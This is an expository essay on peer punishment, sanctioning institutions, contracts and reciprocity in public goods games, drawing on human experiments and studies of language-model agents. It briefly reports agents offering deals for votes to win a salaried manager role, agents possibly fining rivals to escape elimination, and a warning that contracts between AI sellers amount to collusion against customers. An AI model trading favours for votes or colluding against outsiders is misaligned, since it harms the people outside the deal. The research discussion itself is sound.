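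Larger errors weaken the deterrent and also punish contributors. Suppose punishers in the five-player game catch a free-rider half the time and mistake a contributor for a free-rider 10% of the time. Contributing then lowers a player's chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points, so the fine has to rise from 6 units to 15 to deter free-riding. Even if everyone contributes, mistaken fines and the cost of imposing them use up a fifth of the surplus.

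People seem to punish too readily when they are unsure what others contributed. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) gave participants unreliable information about one another's contributions. Participants still fined each other, and when the information was poor enough, the fines failed to sustain cooperation and left groups worse off.

### Do people do this outside the laboratory?

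Francesco Guala argued in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012) that these experiments show that people are willing to punish, but not that costly peer punishment sustains cooperation in real communities. He found no evidence that the small egalitarian societies anthropologists have studied enforce cooperation this way. Their members rely on responses that burden the punisher less, such as gossip, ridicule and avoidance. He argued that communities that do solve social dilemmas typically have institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on punishers.

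Gächter replied in a published commentary that an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. If everyone expects free-riders to be fined, few people free-ride and an observer sees few fines. The 50-round games fit this account, but Fehr and Gächter's ten-round games fit it less well, because fines were still costing partners a good deal in the last round. The reply also makes the theory hard to test, because there would be no fines whether the threat worked or didn't exist.

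Another reply cites cases where people do carry out costly punishment. *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) reported that the Turkana, herders in East Africa, beat or fine men who desert or show cowardice in cattle raids. But the community decides on these punishments together, which is close to what Guala described. Fehr and Gächter's own example is similar. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs.

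Guala's objection holds up fairly well against punishment by isolated individuals at a loss to themselves, and less well against punishment in general. Whether it applies to AI agents depends partly on design. Most of the sanctions that take people little effort depend on a shared social life, and software agents would have only the sanctions that their developers or the service provide.

### Rules that tell AI agents to punish

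*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) tested whether a group of agents does better with rules it writes itself or with rules found by an outside search. In its public goods game, six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each received 10 tokens per round for 40 rounds. Contributions were multiplied by 1.5. Agents could see each other's contributions and could spend 1 to 3 tokens to fine another agent, who lost 3 tokens for each one spent. Every ten rounds, an overseer eliminated the poorest agent, leaving two at the end.

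Some groups had no rules. In others, the agents could propose changes to an initially blank rule set every ten rounds and adopt them by majority vote. A third set of groups received fixed rules from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote candidate rules and kept those that scored well in simulated games. The best evolved set had three rules:

- contribute all 10 tokens every round
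- spend 1 token on fining a player who gave less than 10 in the previous round, with a limit of 1 token per round
- announce the intention to contribute fully

The second rule is enough to deter free-riding if everyone follows it. With six agents, a lone free-rider saves 7.5 tokens but loses 15 in fines from the other five. The limit weakens this deterrent when there are more free-riders. With two, fines from the four contributors take only 6 tokens from each free-rider on average.

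The stability score, from 0 to 1, combined the agents' wealth, relative to what full contribution would earn, with the share of agents that survived, minus a penalty for tokens spent on fines. Averaged over ten runs each, agents scored 0.472 under the evolved rules, 0.376 under their own rules and 0.336 with no rules.

Niranjani and colleagues then ran the game again with different multipliers, keeping the evolved rules the same. The last column of this table is a new calculation of the score for a group in which nobody contributes and nobody pays for fines:

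| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules | No contributions or fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.60 |

With a multiplier of 0.75, every 10 tokens contributed return only 7.5 to the group, so everyone does best if no one contributes. The evolved rules still require full contribution, so they go from being the best rules to the worst. Their score hardly changes because it compares the agents' wealth with what full contribution would earn, but the agents' actual earnings halve, from 15 tokens a round to 7.5. A free-rider would now increase the group's total earnings, but would still lose more in fines than it saved by not contributing.

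People also use fines to enforce contributions that harm the group. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) had groups of four play a game with a multiplier of 0.8, so every contribution reduced the group's total earnings. The option to fine raised average contributions from 0.7 units a round to 3.4. Over 20 rounds, these extra contributions cost each participant about 10.8 units, before counting the fines. In a follow-up survey, more than half of respondents still rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Being able to fine a specific person therefore doesn't ensure that the rule being enforced is a good one.

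#### What the fines contributed

The success of the evolved rules at a multiplier of 1.5 can't be credited to punishment alone, because the rules also require full contribution. The agents almost always obeyed, so there was rarely anyone to punish, and their scores are close to the 0.475 that full contribution would give. Niranjani and colleagues didn't test the same rules without the fine, so its effect is unknown.

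Fines may have done more harm than good in the groups without rules. The paper's appendix lists zero spending on fines in every public goods run, but its other figures suggest otherwise. At a multiplier of 1, contributions only move tokens between agents, so the group can lose wealth only through fines or missed turns. Groups without rules ended up with about 13% less than they should have had, compared with 2% to 3% less in groups that wrote their own rules and practically no loss in groups with evolved rules. The published scores also include small deductions that match fines of this size.

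The overseer gave agents a reason to fine one another that was unrelated to free-riding. An agent at risk of elimination could spend 1 token to make a rival lose 3. If agents did fine rivals for this reason, the evolved rules may have helped partly by limiting fines.

#### Why the agents never proposed fines

Niranjani and colleagues emphasize that agents writing their own rules did not propose costly peer punishment in any of 30 runs. Only 10 of those runs were in the public goods game, though. The others were in a trading game or a grid world where agents gathered resources.

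In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents adopted rules that included a penalty, such as an automatic deduction for contributing too little. Nothing in the simulation carried out these deductions, so the rules depended on voluntary compliance. The agents may have been willing to vote for sanctions but expected an authority to impose them. This explanation is narrower than Niranjani and colleagues' conclusion that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members, and it fits the adopted rules better.

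The instructions may also have influenced the result. The prompt for the evolutionary search listed punishment among the available actions, and a separate evaluation prompt included questions about whether the rules resisted free-riding and used punishment strategically. The agents' game instructions mentioned fines, but their prompt for proposing rules contained only general questions, such as whether the rules had gaps and why agents were being eliminated. The agents also voted on proposals without debating them.

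### Small models that fine the wrong players

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had language models play the game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with people. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each. They played with and without a punishment stage, in which each agent could assign up to 10 points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. All the models were from the Qwen 2.5 family and ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

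Teo puts the increase in people's final-round contributions at about 12 tokens when fines are available. For the models, contributions fell slightly at every size. The targeting figure below is the change in punishment received for each extra token contributed, so a positive number means that higher contributors received more:

| Parameters | Final contribution, no fines | Final contribution, fines | Targeting |
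|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Three of the six models punished higher contributors more. Retaliation doesn't seem to explain this, because the fines an agent received had almost no relation to the fines it imposed in the next round. In two of the three models, the pattern also appeared in the first round, before any agent had been fined. Teo suggests that these agents reflexively picked out the most conspicuous contributor.

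The largest model mostly fined low contributors, as people in many cities do, yet its contributions didn't rise either. Fining the right agents may not help if they don't respond to fines. In the version without fines, Teo found little sign that the models adjusted to what happened from round to round.

The measurements are also rough. When Teo's software couldn't read an agent's answer, it recorded a fine of zero, so the true amount of punishment may be higher. The targeting figures varied substantially with the wording of the instructions, and Teo says they need replication.

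These results are weak evidence of how current models would use fines. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, even its 32-billion-parameter version is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the targeting reversed within the one model family that Teo tested. Niranjani and colleagues used only GPT-OSS-120B, which is newer and larger but also well behind the leading models. The arithmetic of fines doesn't depend on the model, but a developer would have to measure whom a particular model punishes and how it reacts to punishment, using more than one wording. When Teo called the same fine "points" instead of "punishment", the 14-billion-parameter model's final contributions fell from 10.7 tokens to 5.9.

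## Sanctioning institutions and who pays for them

Fining a free-rider costs a group little, but each member does better if somebody else pays for it. Suppose that in the five-player game, with 10 units each and a multiplier of 2, four members contribute everything and one free-rides. Two of the contributors also spend 1 unit each on fines. At the usual rate, each unit spent takes 3 from the free-rider, so the free-rider loses 6 units, which cancels the gain from not contributing. The free-rider ends the round with 20 units, the two who only contribute with 16 each, and the two who also pay for fines with 15 each.

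Contributing while leaving others to fine free-riders is called second-order free-riding. If players copy whoever earns more, this strategy gradually replaces punishing. In this group, losing one of the two punishers makes free-riding more profitable again, because the free-rider loses only 3 units and ends with 23, compared with 20 for contributing.

A player can still gain by paying for all the fines alone if the free-rider contributes from then on. In the group of five, this costs the player 2 units and earns them 4 more units in every later round. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier, it costs 3.3 units and earns only 0.2 a round, so the player needs 17 rounds to recover the cost.

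Fining the second-order free-riders too doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to pay to impose those fines as well. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, also point out that when everyone contributes, nobody can tell who would refuse to punish. The number of non-punishers can then grow by chance until free-riders return and too few punishers are left to fine them.

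### Competition between groups

Boyd and colleagues argued in 2003 that punishers can survive because the cost of punishing falls as defectors become rare, while the cost of contributing does not. A contributor in the five-player game always ends 10 units behind a free-rider, but a punisher falls behind other contributors only when there is somebody to punish. If everyone means to contribute but fails by accident in 1% of rounds, a player who pays a fair share of the fines loses only about 0.02 units a round.

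Groups with enough punishers also earn more than groups without them. If successful groups grow or others imitate them, this advantage only has to make up for 0.02 units a round instead of 10. Rebers and Koopmans found that participants punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, but didn't punish cooperators more.

This solution takes time and needs several groups that differ from one another, so it can't help a single group without rivals, such as all the users of one online service. It may also be unnecessary, since Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without any selection between groups.

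### Punishing only when enough others will

A lone punisher bears the whole cost of fining defectors and may achieve nothing. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who first check whether enough others will join them. Groups have 18 members and last 25 rounds on average. At the start, each punisher pays to signal that it is willing to punish, then counts the other signals. If there are enough, the punishers contribute and fine anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they do neither and lose only the cost of the signal.

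Fining a free-rider also costs less in this model when several people do it together, because the free-rider is unlikely to harm any of them. A lone punisher pays 1.5 times the cost of a contribution to fine one free-rider. When four people punish together, each pays about 0.09 times the cost of a contribution, or 0.38 times in total, to inflict the same loss.

Suppose punishers act only if at least three others signal that they will too. A punisher gains from following this rule only in a group with exactly four punishers, because there the fines stop if one drops out. Threshold strategies that withdraw contributions also pay off only in groups with exactly enough members using them. The share of punishers settles where the gains in groups with exactly four balance the losses in all other groups. Members who contribute but never punish can therefore coexist with the punishers without replacing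 them.

Strategies that withdraw contributions work only if most of the group follows them. Here, four punishers in a group of 18 achieve about two thirds of the gains from higher thresholds, because their fines make the other 14 cooperate too.

When nobody defects, the only cost is the signal. Each player pays it once, and it costs 1.5 times as much as a contribution, or an average of 6% of a contribution per round over 25 rounds. If it cost much less, people would signal that they will punish and then leave the punishing to others.

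When punishers are rare, they die out if groups form at random. With the higher estimate of relatedness among foragers, 0.07, they can spread if each contribution brings the group four times what the contributor gives up and punishment requires no more than three other punishers. The model lets only punishers impose fines, and *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) disputes the result on that ground. Herrmann and colleagues found that fines on contributors were common in some of the cities they studied.

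Field evidence supports the assumption that people coordinate punishment. *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly* (2012) cites studies of small-scale societies without formal coercive institutions, where cooperation depended on disciplining defectors, often at a cost to the punisher. The paper agrees with Guala's earlier argument that real communities coordinate punishment, but disputes his claim that they keep its cost low.

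### A fund paid in advance

A player who has already paid for enforcement doesn't need to signal that they are willing to pay for it. In 1986 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi ran what Sigmund and colleagues describe as the first public goods experiment with punishment. Players could pay into a punishment fund before deciding what to contribute to the public good. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to paying for a police force.

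When members pay into a sanctioning fund in advance, everyone can see who hasn't paid, even in a round when all members contribute to the public good. The fund can therefore fine these second-order free-riders as well as defectors. The drawback is that members pay the same amount whether or not anyone defects.

Sigmund and colleagues simulated random groups of five drawn from a population of 100. Each contribution of 1 unit tripled in value and went to the other four players, so players earned 2 units each if everyone contributed and nothing if nobody did. Paying into the punishment fund took 0.7 units from each player, which left 1.3 units each if everyone contributed and paid. The fund used up 35% of the gains from cooperation in every round, even when there was nobody to punish.

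Players could also stay out of the game and earn 1 unit alone. They tended to copy whoever earned more. When nobody fined second-order free-riders, players who imposed fines individually made up about 95% of the population in the long run, and the fund almost disappeared. When punishers also fined second-order free-riders, the whole population ended up paying into the fund. They earned less than individual punishers would have, but the arrangement was much more stable.

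Neither form of punishment became established when everyone had to take part. When players can stay out, they leave groups full of free-riders for the safe 1 unit, and a few contributors can then start a joint project that earns more. Free-riders eventually exploit that project too, but punishers get another chance to establish themselves each time the cycle repeats. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, had called the same effect surprising in an earlier model of individual fines. An assistant whose user depends on one particular service can't stay out, so the result doesn't apply to the running example.

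A fund can work with much smaller contributions than in these simulations. In the five-player game, deterring one free-rider takes 2 units, or 0.4 from each member, which is 4% of the gains from cooperation. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier, it takes about 0.03 units from each member, or 0.3% of the gains. A fund this small would run short if many members free-rode at once.

### One punisher for the whole group

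Letting everyone punish can also produce too much punishment. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* tested groups of ten and reports that groups whose members could punish for free sometimes earned less than groups whose members paid 1 cent to punish. When punishment was free, players punished defectors so heavily that they lowered the whole group's earnings.

In *Constraining free-riding in public goods games*, O'Gorman, Henrich and van Vugt tested letting a single group member impose fines. 136 students at the University of Kent played in groups of four that changed every round. Each had 20 units, and every contributed unit returned half a unit to each member. After six rounds without fines, some participants played six more in which everyone could impose fines. Others played six in which only one member of each group, picked at random by the computer, could impose them.

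Letting one group member fine the others raised contributions about as much as letting all four members do so. Compared with groups that still had no fines, contributions were an estimated 5.5 units higher with one punisher and 6.2 units higher with four, and the gap between the two could be due to chance. Over so few rounds, fines reduced earnings in both cases, but by less with one punisher (5.5 units) than with four (11.6 units).

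The chosen punisher still had to pay to punish and could have kept the money, but had nobody else to leave the job to. Chosen members punished on 57% of occasions, compared with 39% when everyone could punish. They also seemed to consider only how much the other person had contributed, whereas when everyone could punish, low contributors sometimes fined people who had given more than they had.

### People choosing between institutions

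The researchers imposed the rules in all of these experiments, but the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let people choose them. Their 84 participants played 30 rounds in groups of 12. In every round, each person chose a community with or without sanctions, then received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared only within the chosen community.

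Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning community could spend on fining or rewarding one another. Each token spent took 3 tokens from the person fined or gave 1 to the person rewarded. If everyone contributed fully and no one was fined, each person earned 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if everyone free-rode.

Many people at first preferred the community without sanctions, as Giberson (2006) noted in a comment on the study. By the last round, 93% had chosen the one with sanctions. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. They had set criteria in advance for the shares of people moving, the contributions and the earnings, and five of the seven laboratories met all of them. These are last-round results from the original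 and four of the laboratories, with contributions and earnings in tokens:

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Contribution without | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
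| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Warsaw and Oxford did not meet the criteria because their difference in earnings could have been due to chance. Participants in Warsaw contributed almost as much as those in Zurich but earned over 4 tokens less, so sanctions probably used up much of the benefit.

In a commentary on the original study, Henrich (2006) linked such migration to competition between groups, since people who copy or join the successful tend to end up in cooperative groups. But when Willis and colleagues simulated users who copied one another, selfishness spread in the larger groups, likely in part because a selfish assistant kept benefiting from the restraint of others. In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, someone who avoided sanctions also lost access to the contributions that the sanctions supported.

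### Early language models with the same choice

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted this experiment for language models in early 2025, with seven copies of one model playing 15 rounds. The tokens, the multiplier and the prices of fines and rewards stayed the same. Agents saw what the others had done but couldn't talk, and the labels that identified them changed every round. The prompts described the rules without telling the agents what to aim for. The last column gives the number of punishments per reward:

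| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
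| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The figures for people come from the original study, and the 92.9% is from its last round. Most models were tested five times, but o1-preview and the high-reasoning o3-mini were tested only once.

People mostly punished, while every model mostly rewarded. Rewards are a weak basis for cooperation in this game. With all seven agents in one community, contributing 20 tokens costs an agent 15.4 tokens after counting its share of the pool. The others would have to give each contributor 15.4 tokens every round to offset this. If everyone contributes and rewards everyone else, these payments cancel out, but an agent that stops paying them gains 15.4 tokens a round. The others can deter free-riding by spending 5.1 tokens on fines, and they spend nothing when nobody free-rides.

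The high contributions in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama groups therefore probably came more from a general willingness to contribute than from the rewards. When the researchers classified the agents' explanations, cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common in groups whose cooperation grew than in groups whose cooperation collapsed. An o1-mini agent justified contributing nothing by pointing out that the community without sanctions could not enforce cooperation.

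A ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't show how much punishment there was. Given their average contribution, the high-reasoning o3-mini agents should each have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without sanctions. They earned 37, less than the 40 they would have earned if they had all free-ridden. Fines probably explain the gap, because each token spent on a fine destroys 4 in total, whereas rewards only move tokens between agents.

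Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasize that reasoning models cooperated less than the others, but that difference has since faded. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in single-round dilemmas, and Gemini did so with or without reasoning. The older GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in the same study's public goods game, although GPT-4o agents had contributed about two thirds of their tokens in the sanctions experiment.

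The instructions may explain much of this difference. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximize its own points and let it play only once, so defecting was the best choice. Agents in the 20-round games of Seyedin and colleagues also had to maximize their own earnings, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 always contributed something.

### Four ways to sustain cooperation

CoopEval mainly aimed to find out what makes such self-interested agents cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: the three just named, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B. They tested every possible combination of models, so most groups were mixed, and repeated each combination three times.

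The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one who names the lower price takes 2 units from the other. Each seller gains by undercutting the other until both name a price of 2.

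Each game came in an unmodified version and with four kinds of added mechanism:

- Under repetition, the same players met again after each round with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, partners changed every round, and players saw their new partners' recent conduct. In one version they also saw how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- A mediator could play on behalf of anyone who delegated to it, following a plan that everybody knew in advance.
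- A contract required players to pay one another depending on what they did.

The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which to use. In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish players, although reputation may require the more detailed records. Universal defection also remains stable under each mechanism.

In the next table, 0% is what players earn if all defect and 100% what they earn if all cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues published the averages for all four games on this scale. The other columns convert their payoffs for single games. The last column shows the public goods game after a simulation in which users kept switching to models that earned more:

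| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods, three players | Public goods after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners only | 32% | 41% | 17% | – |
| Reputation, also earlier partners | 23% | 36% | 10% | – |
| Mediators | 70% | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% | 100% |

Repetition recovered 77% of the possible gains between two players but only 33% among three, a difference the averages obscure. The incentives in the two games are almost the same. In both, the other players together gain twice what a cooperator gives up. Grim trigger also requires the same probability of another round in both games, one half, and the experiment's probability was well above that at 0.8.

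Factors other than group size could also explain the result. The prisoner's dilemma probably appears more often in the models' training data, and a mixed group of three is more likely than a pair to include a model that defects. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game, before they had any moves to respond to.

Reputation performed even worse. Agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Giving agents more information about the past worsened the results. In a public goods game, an accurate record of each player doesn't make the response selective either, because the strategy that supports cooperation in theory is to defect whenever at least one player in the group has a bad record, which also harms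 players with good ones.

When users could switch to successful models, cooperation under repetition rose to 99%, whereas copying led to selfishness in the large groups studied by Willis and colleagues. With only three players, models that cooperated with one another could do well quite often, and users switched to them. This result gives little evidence about a group of 64.

### Mediators and contracts

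A mediator makes cooperation conditional before anyone contributes. Its plan is typically to contribute for everyone if all players delegate to it, and for nobody otherwise. If one player refuses, the mediator withholds all the others' contributions in that same round, so the holdout never gets a round of free-riding. Nobody can mistake this response for selfishness, because the plan is public. The threat harms nobody if all players delegate.

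If somebody does hold out, the effect on the others depends on the game. In CoopEval's public goods game, two contributors with one free-rider earn exactly as much as if nobody contributed. The mediator can therefore take away the holdout's gain at no cost to the two players who delegated. In larger groups, the others do lose. This table shows one round of the five-player game with a single free-rider:

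| Response | Free-rider | Each of the other four | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 16 | 90 |
| Fines of 6 units, with the cost shared equally | 20 | 15.5 | 82 |
| Mediator that contributes only if all delegate | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Contract with 4 units of compensation each | 10 | 20 | 90 |

A mediator could accept a few holdouts, but then agents would benefit from holding out, as they would under any threshold that tolerates some defection. If the mediator accepts none, one faulty assistant in a group of 100 would stop cooperation for everyone. This kind of failure seems to have made mediators less effective in CoopEval, where GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate even when they should have.

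A contract can avoid collateral harm altogether. If it makes a free-rider pay each contributor the mc that the missing contribution would have returned to them, the contributors lose nothing. The free-rider saves (1 − m)c by not contributing, but pays out (n − 1)mc, so free-riding leaves that player worse off by

(n − 1)mc − (1 − m)c = (r − 1)c.

The free-rider bears the whole loss that a missing contribution causes the group, whatever the group's size. In the five-player game, the free-rider pays 4 units to each of the four contributors and ends with 10 instead of 20. Unlike a fine, the payment doesn't reduce the group's total, and no one pays anything if everyone contributes. With several free-riders, the same rule compensates each contributor in full.

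In 94% of cases in the public goods game, the models proposed contracts that made contributing at least as profitable as free-riding, whatever the other players did. Their plans for mediators succeeded less often in this game.

But somebody has to enforce the contract, and in CoopEval the researchers' software did so for free. In practice, enforcement needs a record of each agent's conduct, an authority that can collect money and a way to transfer it between users. An online service could provide all three by charging assistants for excess requests and crediting those that were slowed down. Its operator would then bear the cost of enforcement and probably pass it on in its prices.

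Players must also agree to be bound by the contract. In a large group, someone who expects the others to sign anyway can refuse and keep free-riding, which is a form of second-order free-riding. A service can avoid this problem by making the contract a condition of access.

### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

Communities have funded their own enforcement for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990), and Sigmund and colleagues cite mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries as examples. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined owners for sending too many cows to the alpine pasture could keep half of each fine, so offenders funded the reward for monitoring.

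Ostrom found that in long-lasting commons the monitors were usually the users themselves or people accountable to them. Sanctions were graduated, with mild penalties for a first offence and heavier ones for repeated or serious offences. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom ran with James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups sharing a commons did best when they could talk and had chosen their own sanctioning system. When they could fine each other but not talk, the fines used up much of what they gained. These communities and laboratory groups were small, though, and the field findings come from commons that had survived.

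Graduated sanctions limit the damage from mistakes. In the earlier example, where punishers catch a free-rider half the time and mistake a contributor for one 10% of the time, fines had to be 15 units to deter free-riding, and mistakes used up a fifth of the surplus. Suppose instead that monitors with the same error rates warn a player after one apparent offence and impose a fine only after two in a row. A persistent free-rider is then fined in 25% of rounds and a contributor in 1%. The fine has to rise to 25 units, but mistaken fines and the cost of imposing them use up only about 3% of the surplus.

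Under the simple version of this rule, a player who free-rides in every second round pays a fine in only 5% of rounds and still gains overall. Monitors therefore have to remember offences for longer than two rounds, which requires players to keep the same identity. Anonymous assistants that can start again under a new name would always count as first offenders.

### Error, capture and outdated rules

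Giving one body the power to punish avoids duplicated fines but leaves nobody to correct its mistakes. If monitors each misread 10% of contributions, three independent monitors deciding by majority would misread about 3%. Three copies of the same language model might make the same mistakes, which would keep the error rate close to 10%.

Whoever runs the institution can also use it for private gain. Sigmund and colleagues don't model who oversees the enforcers. An official who keeps half of every fine has a reason to invent offences. In experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, some agents offered deals for votes when the manager's job came with a salary.

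Contracts can be one-sided even if everyone signs them, so a high group total doesn't mean that every member gained. In CoopEval's public goods game, Tewolde and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of only 0.85 units under contracts, less than the 1 unit it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation without payments. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, though the figures are uncertain because they varied a lot between repetitions.

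An institution may also serve its members at the expense of outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues warn of such collusion. In one of their games, the traveler's dilemma, full cooperation means that both sellers charge the highest price. Contracts and mediators each recovered about 70% of the possible gains, which would have meant higher prices for the sellers' customers.

Rules can stay in force after they have stopped being useful. Niranjani and colleagues' agents kept contributing under their evolved rules even when contributions lost money for the group. The fund in Sigmund and colleagues' simulations is similarly stable. It fines anyone who stops paying for it, so no single member gains by withholding the fee, even though everyone would earn 2 units instead of 1.3 if individual fines could do the same job.

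The option of staying out limits how much a fund can charge. A player in those simulations can always earn 1 unit alone, so a fund that charged more than 1 unit would leave its members worse off than staying out. Participants in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues could also leave the sanctioning community in any round. A user whose assistant needs one particular service has no such alternative and depends on whoever sets that service's rules.

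## Directing reciprocity outside the shared pool

A player can respond to a free-rider without harming anyone else by continuing to contribute to the shared pool and responding in a separate interaction with that player. For example, neighbours who share a well may also lend each other tools, and they may stop lending to a household that takes too much water. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) argue in *Positive interactions promote public cooperation* that groups can sustain cooperation if their members can target individuals, and that fines are only one way to do so.

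Pessimistic models of large groups may also understate reciprocity, because much of the interaction in a large group is between two people. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, models a group whose members meet in random pairs and can help each other. In a group of 100, a player meets any particular member only once in 99 dealings on average, so personal experience is of little use and players have to rely on shared reputations. Phelps finds that reciprocity based on personal experience and reciprocity based on reputation both persist at intermediate group sizes.

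Reciprocity between pairs does not by itself protect the shared pool. Two neighbours can lend each other tools for years while both overuse a shared well. Their lending protects the well only if each makes it depend on how much water the other takes.

### What a private relationship has to be worth

In the five-player game with 10 units each and a multiplier of 2, a player gains 6 units a round by free-riding. Suppose some players also help each other in pairs, where the helper gives up 2 units and the partner gains 6. If a player free-rides, its partners refuse to help it in the next round. They resume helping afterward if it contributed and helped them during that round.

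A player who plans to free-ride should also refuse to help its partners in the same round, since it will lose their help anyway. With k partners it saves 6 + 2k units now and loses 6k in the next round. More generally, if help costs a and is worth b, the threat deters free-riding when

k(δb − a) ≥ (1 − m)c,

where δ is the weight on the next round, m the marginal return and c the contribution. The term in brackets is what a relationship is worth beyond the minimum that keeps the two partners helping each other. If they are barely willing to help each other as it is, their relationship can't support contributions to the pool as well.

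With δ at 0.9, each partner in the example adds 3.4 units of deterrence. The last column repeats the earlier figures for withdrawal:

| Group size | Free-rider's gain | Partners who must refuse help | Players who must withdraw from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 3 | 55 |

In the group of 100, the free-rider loses 18 units from three refusals and its partners save 6, so the group loses 12 units in total. The 55 withdrawals would make the group lose 550. The other 96 players lose nothing from the refusals. Ending the relationships permanently would be a harsher threat, but each partner would give up the 4 units a round that it gains from the exchange, and might not go through with it.

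Economists and biologists study such threats as linked games, in which players respond in one game to what happened in another. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) simulated pairs of players who played two prisoner's dilemmas at once and tended to copy whoever earned more. A player who cooperated gave up 1 unit in either game, and the other player received 5 units in one game and 3 in the other. When players had to treat the games separately, they cooperated 74% of the time in the more valuable game and 38% in the other. When they could link the games, these figures rose to 87% and 64%. Players typically learned to cooperate less in both games after a defection in either.

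Linking games does not always give players more leverage. Donahue and colleagues note that linking identical games leaves the possible equilibrium outcomes unchanged, because a player can also defect in all of them at once. Linking helps most when one game is valuable enough to support cooperation in another.

People link games too, but may not cooperate more as a result. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) reports an experiment with 316 students in the UK. Players could pay 2 points to give a partner 4 points in one game and 3 points in another. Students who played only one game cooperated 79% of the time in the 4-point game and 70% in the 3-point game. Those who played both with the same partner cooperated 61% and 54% of the time, respectively.

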